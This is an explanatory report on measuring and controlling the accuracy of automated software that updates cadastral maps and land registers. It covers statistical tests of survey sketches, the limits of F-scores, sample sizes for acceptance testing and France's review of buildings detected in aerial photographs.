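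Another measurement can settle the matter. Suppose a neighbouring sketch also gives the distance BC, as 7.33 m. The software can now compare each of the four distances with the value that the other three imply:

| Distance | Value read | Test value |
|---|---|---|
| BC, misread | 1.35 m | 155 |
| BC, neighbouring sketch | 7.33 m | 103 |
| AB | 12.40 m | 63 |
| AC | 19.75 m | 63 |

All four exceed 3.3, because one bad measurement disturbs the comparison for every other, but the misread distance has the highest value. If the software leaves it out and repeats the test, the remaining distances disagree by only 2 centimetres and pass. Testing measurements one at a time in this way is called data snooping, and *Network quality control* (Teunissen, 2006), a textbook from Delft, covers it in detail.

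It is still worth opening the sketch before deleting the number. If the sketch reads 7.35, the software misread it. If it reads 1.35, the surveyor probably made the mistake decades ago, and retraining the network won't help.

In general, the smallest error the test can detect in a measurement is 4.1 × σ / √r, where σ is the measurement's standard deviation and r is its redundancy number, the fraction of an error that shows up as a correction to that measurement. With three distances, r is one third, which is why a 6-metre error led to a 2-metre correction. The second measurement of BC raises r to 0.6 and lowers the smallest detectable error from 0.21 m to 0.16 m. If r is zero, the other measurements provide no check on it, and the test will miss an error of any size.

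### Adjusting 200 sketches together

A single sketch often has few redundant measurements, so Kadaster combines it with neighbouring sketches. *Renewal of the Cadastral Map of The Netherlands, an iterative adjustment approach* (van den Heuvel, Lucassen and colleagues) describes how the software tests each sketch separately, then with the neighbours linked to it, and finally in a network of around 200 sketches, which takes minutes to calculate.

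Least squares finds the coordinates that best fit the distances written on the sketches. For each measurement, the software takes the difference between the written value and the value that the coordinates imply, divides it by the measurement's standard deviation and squares the result. It then finds the coordinates that make the sum of these squares smallest. Dividing by the standard deviation gives precise measurements more influence than rough ones.

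Kadaster adjusts each large network twice. The first adjustment leaves out the links to the maps and tests whether the measurements and the links between sketches are consistent with each other. Kadaster then adds the control points and the links to the topographic and cadastral maps, and tests everything again. This order helps to locate errors, because if a network passes without the maps and fails with them, the fault is probably in the links to the maps or in the maps themselves.

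The software uses an F-test to check whether the whole network fits as well as expected from the assumed precisions. A w-test checks one measurement at a time, as in the example, and a T-test checks several values together, such as both coordinates of a control point.

Some points have too few measurements to fix their position, which would make the calculation fail. Kadaster avoids this by giving every point an approximate starting position with a standard deviation of 20 metres, which is loose enough to have hardly any effect on well-measured points. But poorly measured points then get coordinates too, and someone who looked only at the coordinates could not tell which points were poorly measured.

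In Kadaster's software, the drawing of an adjusted sketch shows measurements that passed the test in green and measurements without redundancy, which cannot be tested, in yellow. A list gives each measurement's test value, redundancy and smallest detectable error, with a link to the place on the sketch where the surveyor wrote it. Other systems should also show untested entries separately, because a program that reports only "passed" or "failed" will usually count them as passed, which inflates the pass rate.

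Redundancy is lowest at the edge of a network, where the neighbouring sketches are missing. Kadaster therefore plans overlapping networks for testing, so that each measurement lies well inside at least one of them. The networks for the final coordinates do not overlap, because each sketch should count only once.

Some of the redundancy comes from assumptions. Most buildings have square corners, so where two walls meet at nearly 90 degrees, the software proposes that the angle is exactly 90, and a person confirms it. This adds a condition to the calculation, which can expose a misread wall length. But if the corner is really 88 degrees, the condition is false and can cause a false alarm or pull the points slightly out of place.

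Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work in an archive this large. Van den Heuvel and colleagues estimate that the whole country involves on the order of 500 million observations, or about 100 per sketch. If Kadaster tested each observation at the 0.1% level and all were correct, it would still get half a million false alarms, and about one sketch in ten would contain at least one.

### Fitting the old map to the result

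The adjusted sketches supply accurate points but not a complete map, because some boundaries appear in no usable sketch. Kadaster therefore keeps the existing map and moves its lines to fit the new points.

A person or the software first records which new points belong to which parts of the old map. Sometimes a new point is the same as an old one. More often it lies on an old boundary line, because surveyors frequently measured parts of two boundaries and constructed the corner where they cross. Another least-squares adjustment then moves the old map so that these relations hold.

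The outcome depends on how much weight the old map gets. In a trial, van den Heuvel, Lucassen and their colleagues gave its points a standard deviation of 2 metres. They chose a figure far worse than the map's real precision so that the old positions would have little influence on the new ones. They also assumed that the errors of points up to 100 metres apart are related, and more strongly the closer the points are, so when the software moves a measured corner, nearby corners without measurements move with it.

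Moving neighbouring points along with a measured one is sensible if the old map has shifted as a block, as in the Greek district of Stavraki. But if a draughtsman misplaced only one corner, this adjustment also moves neighbours that were right. The calculation's error margins grow with distance from a measured point, which accounts for some of this uncertainty. A quality label on the finished map should record those margins, because the moved lines look as sharp as the measured ones.

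Computing time limits how much of the map the software can adjust at once, because twice as many points take about eight times as long. The researchers estimated that adjusting 10,800 map points and 2,160 sketch points would take 10 minutes and use 40 gigabytes of memory on the processor they used. Kadaster therefore plans to update the map piece by piece, using each result as the starting point for the next. An undetected error in one piece can then affect the adjacent one.

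The trial was the first to take real sketches through the whole process, and it used 196 of them from a rural area. The adjustments helped the team find and correct errors in reading and linking, and the calculated margins became much smaller wherever the old map was linked to the sketches. The paper shows that the process works from start to finish, but it doesn't report how many errors were found or how many remained, so it doesn't show what share of misread numbers the tests catch.

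The new map also keeps the old map's topology, meaning which parcels exist and which share a boundary. If the old map lacks a parcel, fitting the map to better coordinates will not add it.

### Errors that fit together

A surveyor usually wrote distances as running totals from the start of the line. In the example, the sketch would show 12.40 at B and 19.75 at C. The distance BC would appear only if the surveyor had measured it separately, perhaps as the width of a house. Without that measurement, the software could read 12.40 as 17.40 and put B 5 metres too far along the line, and the sketch would have no other number to check it against. A link to a neighbouring sketch or to a house corner on the topographic map might reveal the mistake, but a boundary mark in an open field may have no such link.

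Other errors affect several measurements in the same way. If the surveyor's tape had stretched by 1%, the three distances would read 12.28, 7.28 and 19.55 m. The first two would still add up to the third within a centimetre, although the reading for AC would be 20 centimetres too short. Measuring the line again with the same tape would repeat the error. Control points at both ends would reveal the error, because their coordinates do not depend on the tape.

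Wrong links can also misplace a whole sketch without the check detecting it. Suppose builders replaced a house with one of the same shape half a metre further back. If the software links every corner of the old house to the new one, the sketch will fit perfectly but sit half a metre from its correct position. The check will miss this error unless the sketch also has links to neighbours or control points.

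For each kind of error, a designer should ask which other data would contradict it. If none would, a stricter test will not help, and the authority has to add a measurement, have a person check the entry, or show users that nobody has checked it.

### Overlaps, gaps and areas

Rule checks need no statistics and are much cheaper to build. A topology check tests whether parcels overlap or leave gaps between them. It works well on drawings from different surveyors or periods, and it can stop a new parcel from covering part of a neighbour's land.

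A check for gaps and overlaps tests only whether the parcels fit each other. Suppose two adjoining plots each measure 20 by 30 metres, and the software puts their shared 30-metre side 1 metre too far east. The western plot now has 630 square metres and the eastern one 570, but there is no gap or overlap, and the total is still 1,200. In a database that stores each shared boundary only once, no gap or overlap can form along that boundary, so the check will pass wherever the line lies.

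Comparing each parcel's area with the area in its deed could catch this error, since both plots are 5% off. Smaller shifts may stay within the area tolerance.

Larger errors can also leave the area unchanged. If the shared side pivots around its midpoint, so that one end moves a metre east and the other a metre west, each plot gains as much as it loses. If the software moves a whole parcel 10 metres without changing its shape, the area stays the same. In a row of identical plots, swapped parcel numbers pass the area check because every plot matches the area in every deed.

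The comparison is even less useful if the notary copied the area from the cadastre into the deed. The software would then be comparing the cadastre with itself. It could still catch a later change to the map, but not an area that was already wrong when the notary copied it.

### Comparing registers

Governments can also check one register against another. Kadaster's slides *Legal reliability of the Cadastre* (2018) show the Dutch cadastre as part of a system of key registers that also covers persons, businesses, addresses and buildings. When software enters a new owner, it can look the person up in the population register and check that the name, date of birth and personal number belong to the same person. This will catch many misread names, because most misspellings won't match anyone in the register.

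Checking an entry against the population register will not catch the wrong person if that person exists. If software reads a deed and picks the father instead of the son of the same name, the entry will pass because the father is real and his details are correct. To catch this error, the software must compare the entry with the deed again, preferably using a different program or a different part of the text, such as the date of birth.

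The population register can also show that an owner has died. If the cadastre still lists the person as owner, the heirs may not have registered the inheritance. This gives the agency a case to investigate, but the date of death is not enough to determine who inherited the house. Ownership through long possession may not appear in any register.

Registers can agree closely and still be wrong. According to van der Vlist and de Man, Statistics Netherlands found that almost 100% of the links between persons and addresses were correct in 2024, although some people do not live at their registered address.

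Comparing two sources can't reveal an error that both contain. Suppose two registers record the same 100,000 facts, and 1% of the entries in each are wrong. If the errors are independent, both registers will be wrong about the same fact in only about 10 cases, and usually in different ways, so the comparison will expose nearly all of the 1,000 errors in the first register. But if the second register copied half of its entries from the first, about 500 wrong entries will match and go undetected.

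Copying between registers is easy to overlook because the registers may belong to different agencies and use different software. Two machine-learning models can also share errors if their developers trained them on the same mislabelled examples. Before an authority accepts a match as evidence, it should trace each entry to its original document or measurement, because a match between entries from the same source shows only that they were copied consistently.

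## Testing accuracy before the software is used

Automatic checks miss an unknown number of errors. To estimate how many, an authority has to compare a sample of the software's output with better evidence. Kadaster tests the networks that read its field sketches, and its entry in the Algorithm Register describes how it decides whether to adopt a new version.

Kadaster divides its labelled sketches into three sets. The network learns from the training set. After each round of training, Kadaster calculates an F-score on a validation set, and it stops training once the score no longer improves. It then calculates the F-score on a separate test set. If this score is higher than those of earlier training runs, Kadaster puts the new version into use. It has about 200,000 labelled sketches for reading handwriting and 3,000 for detecting lines and objects.

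This is a reasonable way to choose between versions, but it sets no limit on error. A network that scores 0.70 would replace one that scores 0.69, and the entry mentions no minimum score.

Using the same test set to compare versions and to measure the best one also overstates that version's accuracy. Suppose Kadaster trained 20 versions, each with a true F-score of 0.900, and their test scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.005. The highest score would be about 0.909. An authority therefore needs to test the chosen version on a final sample that was not used to choose it.

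### What the F-score leaves out

The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. A program with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. Using the harmonic mean stops a developer from getting a high score by reporting only the few easiest cases.

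But very different programs can have the same F-score. The hypothetical building detector from the start of the report had a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%, which gives an F-score of 0.82. A detector with a precision of 75% and a recall of 90% would have the same score. Of the 1,200 new buildings, it would find 1,080 instead of 900, but it would also report 360 buildings that don't exist instead of 100.

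The second detector may be better for a tax office looking for leads, but it is probably worse for software that writes directly to the record. An authority should set separate limits for false positives and false negatives, and use the F-score only to compare versions that meet both.

### Scoring updates instead of pixels

Developers often score image software pixel by pixel. This can be very misleading for boundaries because they are so thin. If boundaries cover 2% of an image, a program that finds none of them still classifies 98% of the pixels correctly.

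*Delineate Anything* (Lavreniuk, Kussul and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accuracy score can depend greatly on whether boundary lines or whole fields are scored. The paper uses intersection over union, which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover together. When the software drew a field boundary a few pixels out of place, it scored only 0.08 for the boundary line but 0.98 for the fields. When it missed part of a boundary and merged neighbouring fields, it scored 0.93 for the line and 0.54 for the fields.

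Scoring whole fields makes more sense for farming, but it is still too lenient for a legal boundary. In one measure, Lavreniuk and colleagues count a field as found if the intersection over union is at least 0.5. On a plot 20 metres wide, the software could place the plot 6.7 metres to one side and still pass. Even at 0.95, their strictest threshold, the plot could be half a metre out, which is more than the 40 centimetre margin of the Dutch label D.

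Mean average precision averages precision over different levels of recall. On this measure, their model scored 0.720 at the loosest threshold and 0.477 averaged over all thresholds, while the best earlier method scored 0.382 and 0.235. This is a large improvement, but the reference data consisted mostly of fields from European farm subsidy maps, and a farmer's field can cover several legal parcels.

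A land authority should score each update as a whole. A parcel division, for example, is correct only if the software divided the right parcel, placed every new boundary within its tolerance, and gave each new parcel the right number and area. High scores on individual items can hide a much lower score for whole updates. If an update contains ten items, each correct 99.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 95% of updates are completely correct. The test should still record which items were wrong, because the authority tolerates some kinds of error more than others.

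### Boundaries that no image shows

If two heirs divide a meadow on paper and put up no fence, a photograph of the meadow looks the same before and after the division, so software cannot be trained to find the new boundary in it. The software might predict that the boundary continues the line of a neighbour's hedge, but only the deed or the heirs can confirm this. *Deep Learning and Earth Observation to Support the Sustainable Development Goals* (2021) states more generally that automated methods depend on visible objects such as fences, paths, walls and changes in land cover.

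In *CadastreVision*, Grift, Persello and Koeva (2024) measured how many Dutch boundaries meet this condition. They combined the cadastral map with aerial and satellite images and found that about 72% of total boundary length is visible. According to GIM International's *Accelerating cadastral mapping with CadastreVision and CadNet*, the researchers selected 90 squares of 10 by 10 kilometres to represent the country's different landscapes. They counted a boundary as visible if it matched an object in Dutch topographic, farming or building data. More than half of the matched segments ran along vegetation and about a third along water.

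The 72% may be too high for testing software on images. A ditch on the topographic map counts as visible even if trees hide it in the photograph. Kadaster also fits new boundaries to the topographic map, which probably makes some of them match better than the measurements alone would.

Even if 72% of boundaries really are visible, software that found all of them and made no false reports would have a recall of 72% and an F-score of 0.84. A test should therefore report recall separately for visible and invisible boundaries. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the software is poor or that few of the area's boundaries are visible.

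The share of parcels with a fully visible outline is also lower than the share of visible boundary length. If every parcel had four equal sides, and each side had an independent 72% chance of being visible, 27% of parcels would have all four sides visible. The real share is probably higher because invisible boundaries tend to occur together. An authority that wants to extract complete parcel outlines from images should measure it.

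### What published detectors achieve

The team that created the CadastreVision dataset also built CadNet, a neural network that draws boundaries from aerial images. According to GIM International, CadNet outperformed two standard networks in a test on a rural part of the dataset and drew lines with fewer breaks. The article gives no scores, so CadNet's error rate cannot be determined from it.

*Visible Cadastral Boundary Delineation in Data-Scarce Countries* (Grift, Persello and Koeva, 2026) reports scores for CadNet in northern Moldova. The researchers used no Moldovan data for training. They first tested the version trained on Dutch data, then trained it further on data from eastern Poland, where the landscape is similar, and tested it again on the same Moldovan land.

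Other studies report higher scores, but on easier or smaller tests. *Detecting Cadastral Boundary from Satellite Images Using U-Net model* (Rahimpour Anaraki, Tahmasbi and Kheradpisheh, 2025) reports a test of a network on two satellite images of Iranian farmland. ISPRS's *Conference Agenda*, the programme of a 2026 congress on photogrammetry and remote sensing, describes a roof detector that combines aerial photographs with three-dimensional points. Its developers tested it on two areas of the standard Vaihingen test dataset.

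| Detector and test | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CadNet in Moldova, Dutch training (Grift and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| CadNet in Moldova, Dutch and Polish training (Grift and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Farm boundaries in Iran (Rahimpour Anaraki and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Roofs in Vaihingen (ISPRS) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The table can't be used to rank the detectors, because they were tested on different features in different places. Roofs are large and visible, while the Moldovan reference data include boundaries that no image shows. For visible boundaries alone, CadNet's recall in Moldova rose from 0.31 to 0.62 after the Polish training.

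The Moldovan test also shows a weakness in Kadaster's rule, which relies on the F-score. For every 1,000 boundary pixels in the reference, the first version of the software found 201 and reported about 375 that were not in the reference. The second version found 415 but reported about 1,530 that were not in the reference. Its F-score is slightly higher, so it would replace the first version under the rule. Grift and colleagues also regard it as better overall. That judgement is fair if people use the lines as a first draft of a missing map, but if the software wrote them to a register, the second version would make about four times as many false entries as the first.

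Even the roof detector would be unsuitable for updating a register unsupervised, since 4% of what it reported as roof was something else, but it is precise enough to produce leads. Boundary software can also save work when a person stays in control. *Deep Learning and Earth Observation to Support the Sustainable Development Goals* describes a drawing tool from the its4land project, tested on images from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Kenya. The tool's boundaries had a precision of 76%, but users needed 38% less time and 80% fewer clicks than when they drew by hand.

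### A reference better than the map

Comparing the software's boundaries with the existing map mostly measures the map's errors. Suppose the map's errors have a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and the software's errors have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the two sets of errors are independent, the differences between the boundaries will have a standard deviation of 20.6 centimetres. If the software were half as accurate, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, that figure would rise only to 22.4 centimetres, so it would be hard to tell from the test which level of accuracy the software had.

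With a new field survey accurate to 2 centimetres, the measured deviations would be 5.4 and 10.2 centimetres, so the authority could clearly tell which software was better. As a rule of thumb, the reference's standard deviation should be at most a third of that of whatever the authority is testing. The reference then inflates the measured deviation by only about 5%.

The published detectors rarely meet this standard. CadastreVision uses the existing Dutch map as its reference, with a buffer of 0.4 metres around each line to allow for errors. If the map's errors in the countryside, measured across the line, also have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the true boundary lies outside the buffer about a third of the time. The Moldovan reference has shifted lines and missing parcels, so some of CadNet's apparent false positives may be real boundaries.

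A reference can also come from the software under test. In *An Automated Framework for Cadastral Parcel Adjustment*, Suwardhi, Ihsan and colleagues moved 6,198 parcels in the Indonesian city of Cimahi to fit lines that software had drawn from drone photographs. They assumed that these lines showed the physical boundaries more accurately than the cadastre did. The average displacement fell from 0.8 metres to between 0.4 and 0.5 metres. If they measured displacement against the same lines, as their method suggests, the result shows that the parcels now fit the software's lines better. Only an independent survey could show whether the parcels are also closer to the true boundaries.

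For deeds, the reference should be the original document, read by people who haven't seen the software's answer. If these readers misread 1% of entries and the software misreads 0.1%, about ten in eleven disagreements will be the readers' errors. Somebody therefore has to check the document again for every disagreement before counting it as a software error.

### Choosing the records

The authority should draw the test records at random from all the updates the software will handle, including faint scans and unusual deeds. If the supplier first removes the sketches it considers unreadable, the accuracy result applies only to the rest.

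Kadaster chose labelled sketches from different regions and periods so that they would be characteristic of the archive. This variety helps a network learn, but the error rate in such a collection may differ from the rate in the archive. If rare types of sketch make up half the collection but only a twentieth of the archive, they will have ten times too much influence on the measured error rate.

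Records for testing should also come from different places than those for training. Adjacent pieces of an aerial photograph often show the same hedge or road, so software can do well on one because it was trained on the other. Grift and colleagues avoided this in their Dutch data by assigning whole squares of 10 by 10 kilometres to training, validation or testing.

To estimate false negatives as well, the authority has to draw a random sample from all parcels or areas, not just those with reported changes, and have someone look for every change in the sample.

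### How many records are enough

Software that makes no errors in a random sample of *n* records may still have a true error rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit on the error rate.

To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the authority therefore needs about 3,000 records without an error. Even a few errors make the required sample much larger:

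| Errors found | Upper limit with 3,000 records | Records needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 0.26% | about 7,750 |
| 5 | 0.35% | about 10,500 |

Three errors in 3,000 records is a measured error rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be 0.26%. A supplier that reports "99.9% accurate" from such a sample has not shown that its software meets a tolerance of 0.1%.

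The authority should set the sample size before testing starts. If it checks 3,000 records and extends the sample to 4,750 whenever it finds one error, software with a true error rate of 0.1% will pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. Further extensions would raise that chance again.

Testing alone is impractical for the rarest and most expensive errors. To show that software enters the wrong owner in fewer than one in 100,000 updates, people would have to check 300,000 records and find no wrong owner, and few authorities will pay for that many checks.

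### Errors concentrated in one group

The overall error rate can be as low as 0.1% even when 5% of the records have an error rate of 2%, if the rest contain no errors. That 5% might be all the handwritten deeds, or all the parcels in one municipality.

A random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 records from this group, and on average three of them would be wrong. Even if all 150 happened to be right, the upper limit on the group's error rate would still be 2%. Confirming an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 records from this group alone.

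The authority can test the software on a stratified sample, dividing the records into groups before the test and drawing a random sample from each. The groups should separate cases where the software might perform differently, such as towns and countryside or typed and handwritten deeds.

When a stratified sample over-represents a small group, the estimate of the overall error rate must weight each group by its share of all records. For example, an authority might find no errors in 1,500 ordinary deeds and 30 errors in 1,500 handwritten ones. The error rate in the combined sample is 1%, but if only 5% of all deeds are handwritten, the estimated overall rate is 0.1%. The 2% rate for handwritten deeds is more useful, because the authority could send those deeds to a person and let the software process the others.

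### Records from the same map sheet

Checking 30 records on each of 100 map sheets takes less work than checking one record on each of 3,000 sheets. But records on the same sheet often share a surveyor, a scan and a coordinate transformation, so they tend to be right or wrong together, and the thirtieth record checked on a sheet adds less information than the first.

Statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of records per sheet and ρ is the correlation between records on the same sheet. With 30 records per sheet and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.9. The 3,000 records therefore provide as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after a test without errors rises from 0.1% to about 0.39%.

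| Map sheets | Records per sheet | Equivalent independent records, if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | about 770 |
| 300 | 10 | about 1,580 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |

If an error always affects a whole sheet, as a wrong coordinate transformation might, the correlation is 1 and the sample from the 100 sheets gives only as much information as 100 independent records. The correlation is hard to estimate from the test, since a sample without errors gives no information about whether errors occur together. The authority has to use earlier data or make a cautious assumption, and spread the sample over as many sheets as possible.

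The 6,084 image patches used in the Moldovan test of CadNet came from only four squares of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres in a single district. Judging by their size, the patches must also have overlapped, so that each spot appeared in about four of them.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Factories have long faced the same problem with deliveries too large to inspect completely. Under acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a fixed number of items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a permitted number are defective. ISO 2859, the international standard for this method, provides tables of sample sizes and permitted defects.

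For map data, the authority has to decide what counts as an item and what counts as a batch. An item could be an update or a parcel, but not a pixel or a square metre. All the updates in a batch should come from the same version of the software and similar source material, because the result for a mixed batch may not be accurate for any of its parts.

Each sampling plan carries the risk of accepting software that is too poor and the risk of rejecting software that is good enough. Under each plan below, software with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass only 5% of the time.

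| True error rate | Chance of acceptance: 3,000 records, no errors permitted | Chance of acceptance: 7,750 records, three errors permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.03% | 41% | 79% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 46% |
| 0.10% | 5% | 5% |

With the smaller sample, software with an error rate of 0.03%, well within the tolerance, would fail more often than it passed. The larger sample costs more than twice as much but gives accurate software a much better chance of passing.

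The first part of ISO 2859 is for a continuing series of batches, and an authority could misread its tables. The tables are based on an acceptance quality limit, roughly the worst average error rate that is tolerable over the whole series. For a batch of 2,000 and a limit of 0.1%, the normal plan is to check 125 items and accept the batch if all are correct. A batch with an error rate of 1% would still pass more than a quarter of the time. To compensate, the standard requires stricter sampling when two of five successive batches fail. Its second part, for isolated batches, is based on an error rate that the inspector wants to reject nearly always, which is closer to what an authority needs when it first approves software.

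Small samples are good at detecting large faults, but they can't prove that a small batch is nearly free of errors. If a bad rule makes 10% of the updates in a batch wrong, a sample of 125 will almost certainly include some of them. But to be 95% sure that a batch of 2,000 updates contains no more than one error, the authority would have to check about 1,550 of them and find no mistakes. An authority can therefore use a large test to approve the software and small samples to stop batches with many errors.

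### New places, images and handwriting

All these calculations assume that future records resemble the sample. In *Operational Change Detection for Geographical Information*, a review from the French mapping agency IGN, Gonthier (2025) finds that machine-learning models often generalize poorly to other places, dates and sensors, and that there is no established method for evaluating new software within a mapping agency's production process. Authorities will therefore have to build their own tests from their own records.

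Training CadNet on a Polish landscape similar to Moldova's doubled its recall for visible boundaries in Moldova, which shows how much the choice of training area matters. Earlier research could not have measured this effect. Grift, Persello and Koeva found in *Cadastral Boundary Delineation using Deep Learning and Remote Sensing Imagery* that previous studies had trained their models on fairly small areas and had not examined how well they worked elsewhere.

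New imagery can change the results even where the land stays the same. *Cadastral Boundary Delineation Using Transfer Learning Approach* describes a test on 200 hectares in Banepa, Nepal, of a model trained on farmland in other regions. The researchers applied it to drone images with pixels of 3, 15 and 30 centimetres and got more generalized results from the coarser images. An authority that buys a sharper camera should repeat its test, because the software may have learned to recognize hedges at a different pixel size.

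The season in which images are taken also matters. Hadir, Adjou and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods for outlining farm parcels use images from a single date and ignore how fields change over the year. A boundary between wheat and grass that is obvious in July may be almost invisible in March.

The old documents that are hardest to read may be rare. If 2% of an archive dates from before 1850, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 documents from that period. Even if the software reads all 60 correctly, the upper limit on its error rate for that period is still 5%. The authority should draw a separate sample for each period in which handwriting, forms or abbreviations differ, or exclude the periods it hasn't tested.

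Precision can fall even when the software's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 90% of new buildings and wrongly reports one on 1% of unchanged parcels. In a new suburb where 10% of parcels have changed, 91% of its reports are right. In an old village where only 1% have changed, 48% are right, because there are far fewer new buildings to find and almost as many false reports per parcel. The authority should not rely on precision measured in the suburb when deciding how to use the software in the village.

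An authority can't rely on the software to detect when conditions have changed. Deep-learning models are often overconfident, as Gonthier notes, so confidence scores may stay high while accuracy falls. A sudden rise in rejected updates or a drop in reported changes is a useful warning sign, but the authority needs a fresh random sample to measure the new error rate.

Retraining also changes the software, so the earlier test result may no longer apply. To keep the cost down, the authority can run both versions on the same new records and have people check every case where the outputs differ. This shows whether the new version is better. If both versions make the same error, their outputs will match, so the authority also has to check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

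## Deciding which updates a person must review

Once an authority measures how often its software is wrong, it must decide which updates a person will check before they take effect. In France, an official checks every missing building the software reports. In Greece, software drafts a legal assessment of a property contract, and a person must approve the assessment. In England, software completes some common applications on its own.

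### How France adds buildings to its map

France's tax administration, the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), keeps the cadastral map. EuroGeographics' *Using and harnessing Artificial Intelligence in the cadastre* (2024), a set of slides by a DGFiP official, describes how surveyors used to learn of new buildings from planning permissions, tour the area, sketch what they found and transfer the sketches to the map. Under the Foncier innovant ("innovative land tax") programme, the work starts with aerial photographs instead.

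The mapping agency IGN photographs the whole country every three years, with pixels of 25 centimetres, according to two members of parliament, Pirès Beaune and Amiel (2025), in *Dysfonctionnements dans la gestion des impôts locaux et leurs conséquences*. A convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, picks out buildings and pools. DGFiP's *Ajout des formes « vues du ciel » au plan cadastral* (2025) sets out the steps that follow:

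1. The software converts each detected building or pool into a vector outline, which is a shape defined by the coordinates of its corners.
2. It straightens the outline so that the corners are square.
3. It compares the outlines with the buildings already on the map and calculates how far the map and the photograph are out of line with each other.
4. It shifts the outlines by that distance so that they fit the map.
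5. It checks which shapes are missing from the map.
6. An official examines each missing shape.
7. The shapes that the official accepts go onto the map with a symbol of their own.

The shift in step 4 matters because buildings on the map may be out of place. Suppose the map shows a row of houses 1.5 metres west of where they stand in the photograph. If the software added a new garage at its position in the photograph, the garage would be 1.5 metres too far east of its house on the map, perhaps on the neighbour's parcel. The shift puts the garage in the right place relative to the house, but gives it the same error as the rest of the row.

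The calculated shifts can also show where the map needs a new survey, according to CNIG's *Réunion du pôle de coordination avec les territoires* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of France's council for geographic information.

According to the minutes, the official in step 6 can accept, reject or move a shape, or ask the surveyors to measure on site. Without the last option, the official would have to guess in doubtful cases.

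A shape's origin remains visible after an official has accepted it. In the map's exchange format, buildings "seen from the sky" have the code 03 and pools the code 66, so users can tell whether an outline came from a photograph or from a surveyor's measurements on the ground. The two outlines can differ even when both are right, for instance because a roof overhangs the walls.

The software also compares the shapes with tax records, since a building can be on the map but untaxed, or the reverse. It assigns each shape to a parcel, and an official checks the result. If the owner seems not to have declared the building, the DGFiP asks them to declare it, usually through an online service. The launch of that service in 2023 led to many wrong housing-tax bills.

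### From pools to garden sheds

The DGFiP first tried the software on swimming pools, which add to a home's taxable value. The trial began in autumn 2021 in nine departments that had about 20% of the taxed pools in mainland France. Pirès Beaune and Amiel report that the trial found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and brought in 10 million euros. In autumn 2022 the DGFiP extended the search to the rest of the mainland, and by June 2023 it had contacted more than 120,000 owners.

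The overseas departments had to wait until the end of 2024, partly because many houses there have blue roofs and the developers first had to train the network not to mistake them for pools.

In 2024 the DGFiP began searching for all kinds of buildings, one third of the country's departments at a time. It planned to add about 280,000 buildings and pools from the first third to the map at the end of 2025. Work on the second third was under way by October 2025, and the last third was due in 2026.

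In May 2026, DGFiP's *PCI NG* (2026) described the map as "partially updated automatically" with the help of Foncier innovant, but gave no new count of objects. The phrase probably refers to detecting and drawing shapes automatically rather than adding them to the map without review, because under the procedure presented seven months earlier, an official decided on every missing shape.

The same slides describe a replacement for the map software, which the DGFiP plans to have ready for editing by the end of 2027. Staff will be able to prepare changes in a private workspace and share them with a small group for validation before merging them into the national map. Reviewers could use this workspace to examine a batch of updates together before any takes effect.

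Boursorama's *Impôts : après les piscines, le fisc s'attaque aux abris de jardin* reports that the search has since moved on to verandas and garden sheds, especially sheds of 10 to 15 square metres. An official still examines each case. Verandas and sheds are harder to detect, since a shed of 3 by 4 metres covers only 12 by 16 pixels. According to the CNIG minutes, the project team wants to try sharper images for finding extensions to existing buildings.

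### Why France accepts so many false detections

The DGFiP told Pirès Beaune and Amiel that more than 60% of the automatic detections are false positives. The software mistakes tarpaulins or solar panels for pools and roofs. It can also assign a real pool to the wrong owner when the pool is closer to the neighbour's house.

The DGFiP chose this setting because a stricter one would have missed more untaxed buildings, which it considered unfair to people who pay their taxes. It accepted the additional false positives because an official checks every case before the administration acts on it.

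An earlier figure is hard to reconcile with the 60%. According to the EuroGeographics slides, the software sent officials 208,800 pools in 2022, and they confirmed 148,700 (71%) as taxable, so only 29% were false. The two figures may cover different periods or kinds of object, but neither source explains the difference.

Reviewing every detection makes sense with either figure. If 60% of detections are false, an official examines 2.5 detections for each real pool. The 148,700 pools had a potential tax revenue of 40 million euros, or about 270 euros each, so the checks would pay for themselves if each cost less than about 108 euros.

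This does not prove that the DGFiP chose the best setting. To judge that, it would have to look at the detections that a slightly stricter setting would have removed. If only one in 50 of those is a real pool, each check yields about 5 euros on average, far less than the average over all detections.

A check can also require more than looking at a photograph. For example, a pool is taxable if it is fixed to the ground and can't be moved without being demolished, and officials often have to write to the owner to find out whether this is so.

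### Buildings that no official sees

Officials review only what the software flags, so they cannot find buildings it missed. The DGFiP's setting should reduce the number of missed buildings, but officials cannot tell from it how many remain.

The software also misses buildings finished after the photographs were taken. If a house is finished a week after the aeroplane passes, the software cannot find it until the next flight, perhaps three years later. In a written question to the government, published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of parliament argued that such photographs do nothing to make the map more current, and called the pool trial unconvincing.

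The DGFiP could estimate how many buildings the software misses by searching a random sample of places or using planning permissions as a second source. If permissions and site visits confirm 1,000 new buildings in an area and the software found 800 of them, its recall for buildings with permission is about 80%. Recall for buildings without permission may differ, for example if owners tend to build those under trees.

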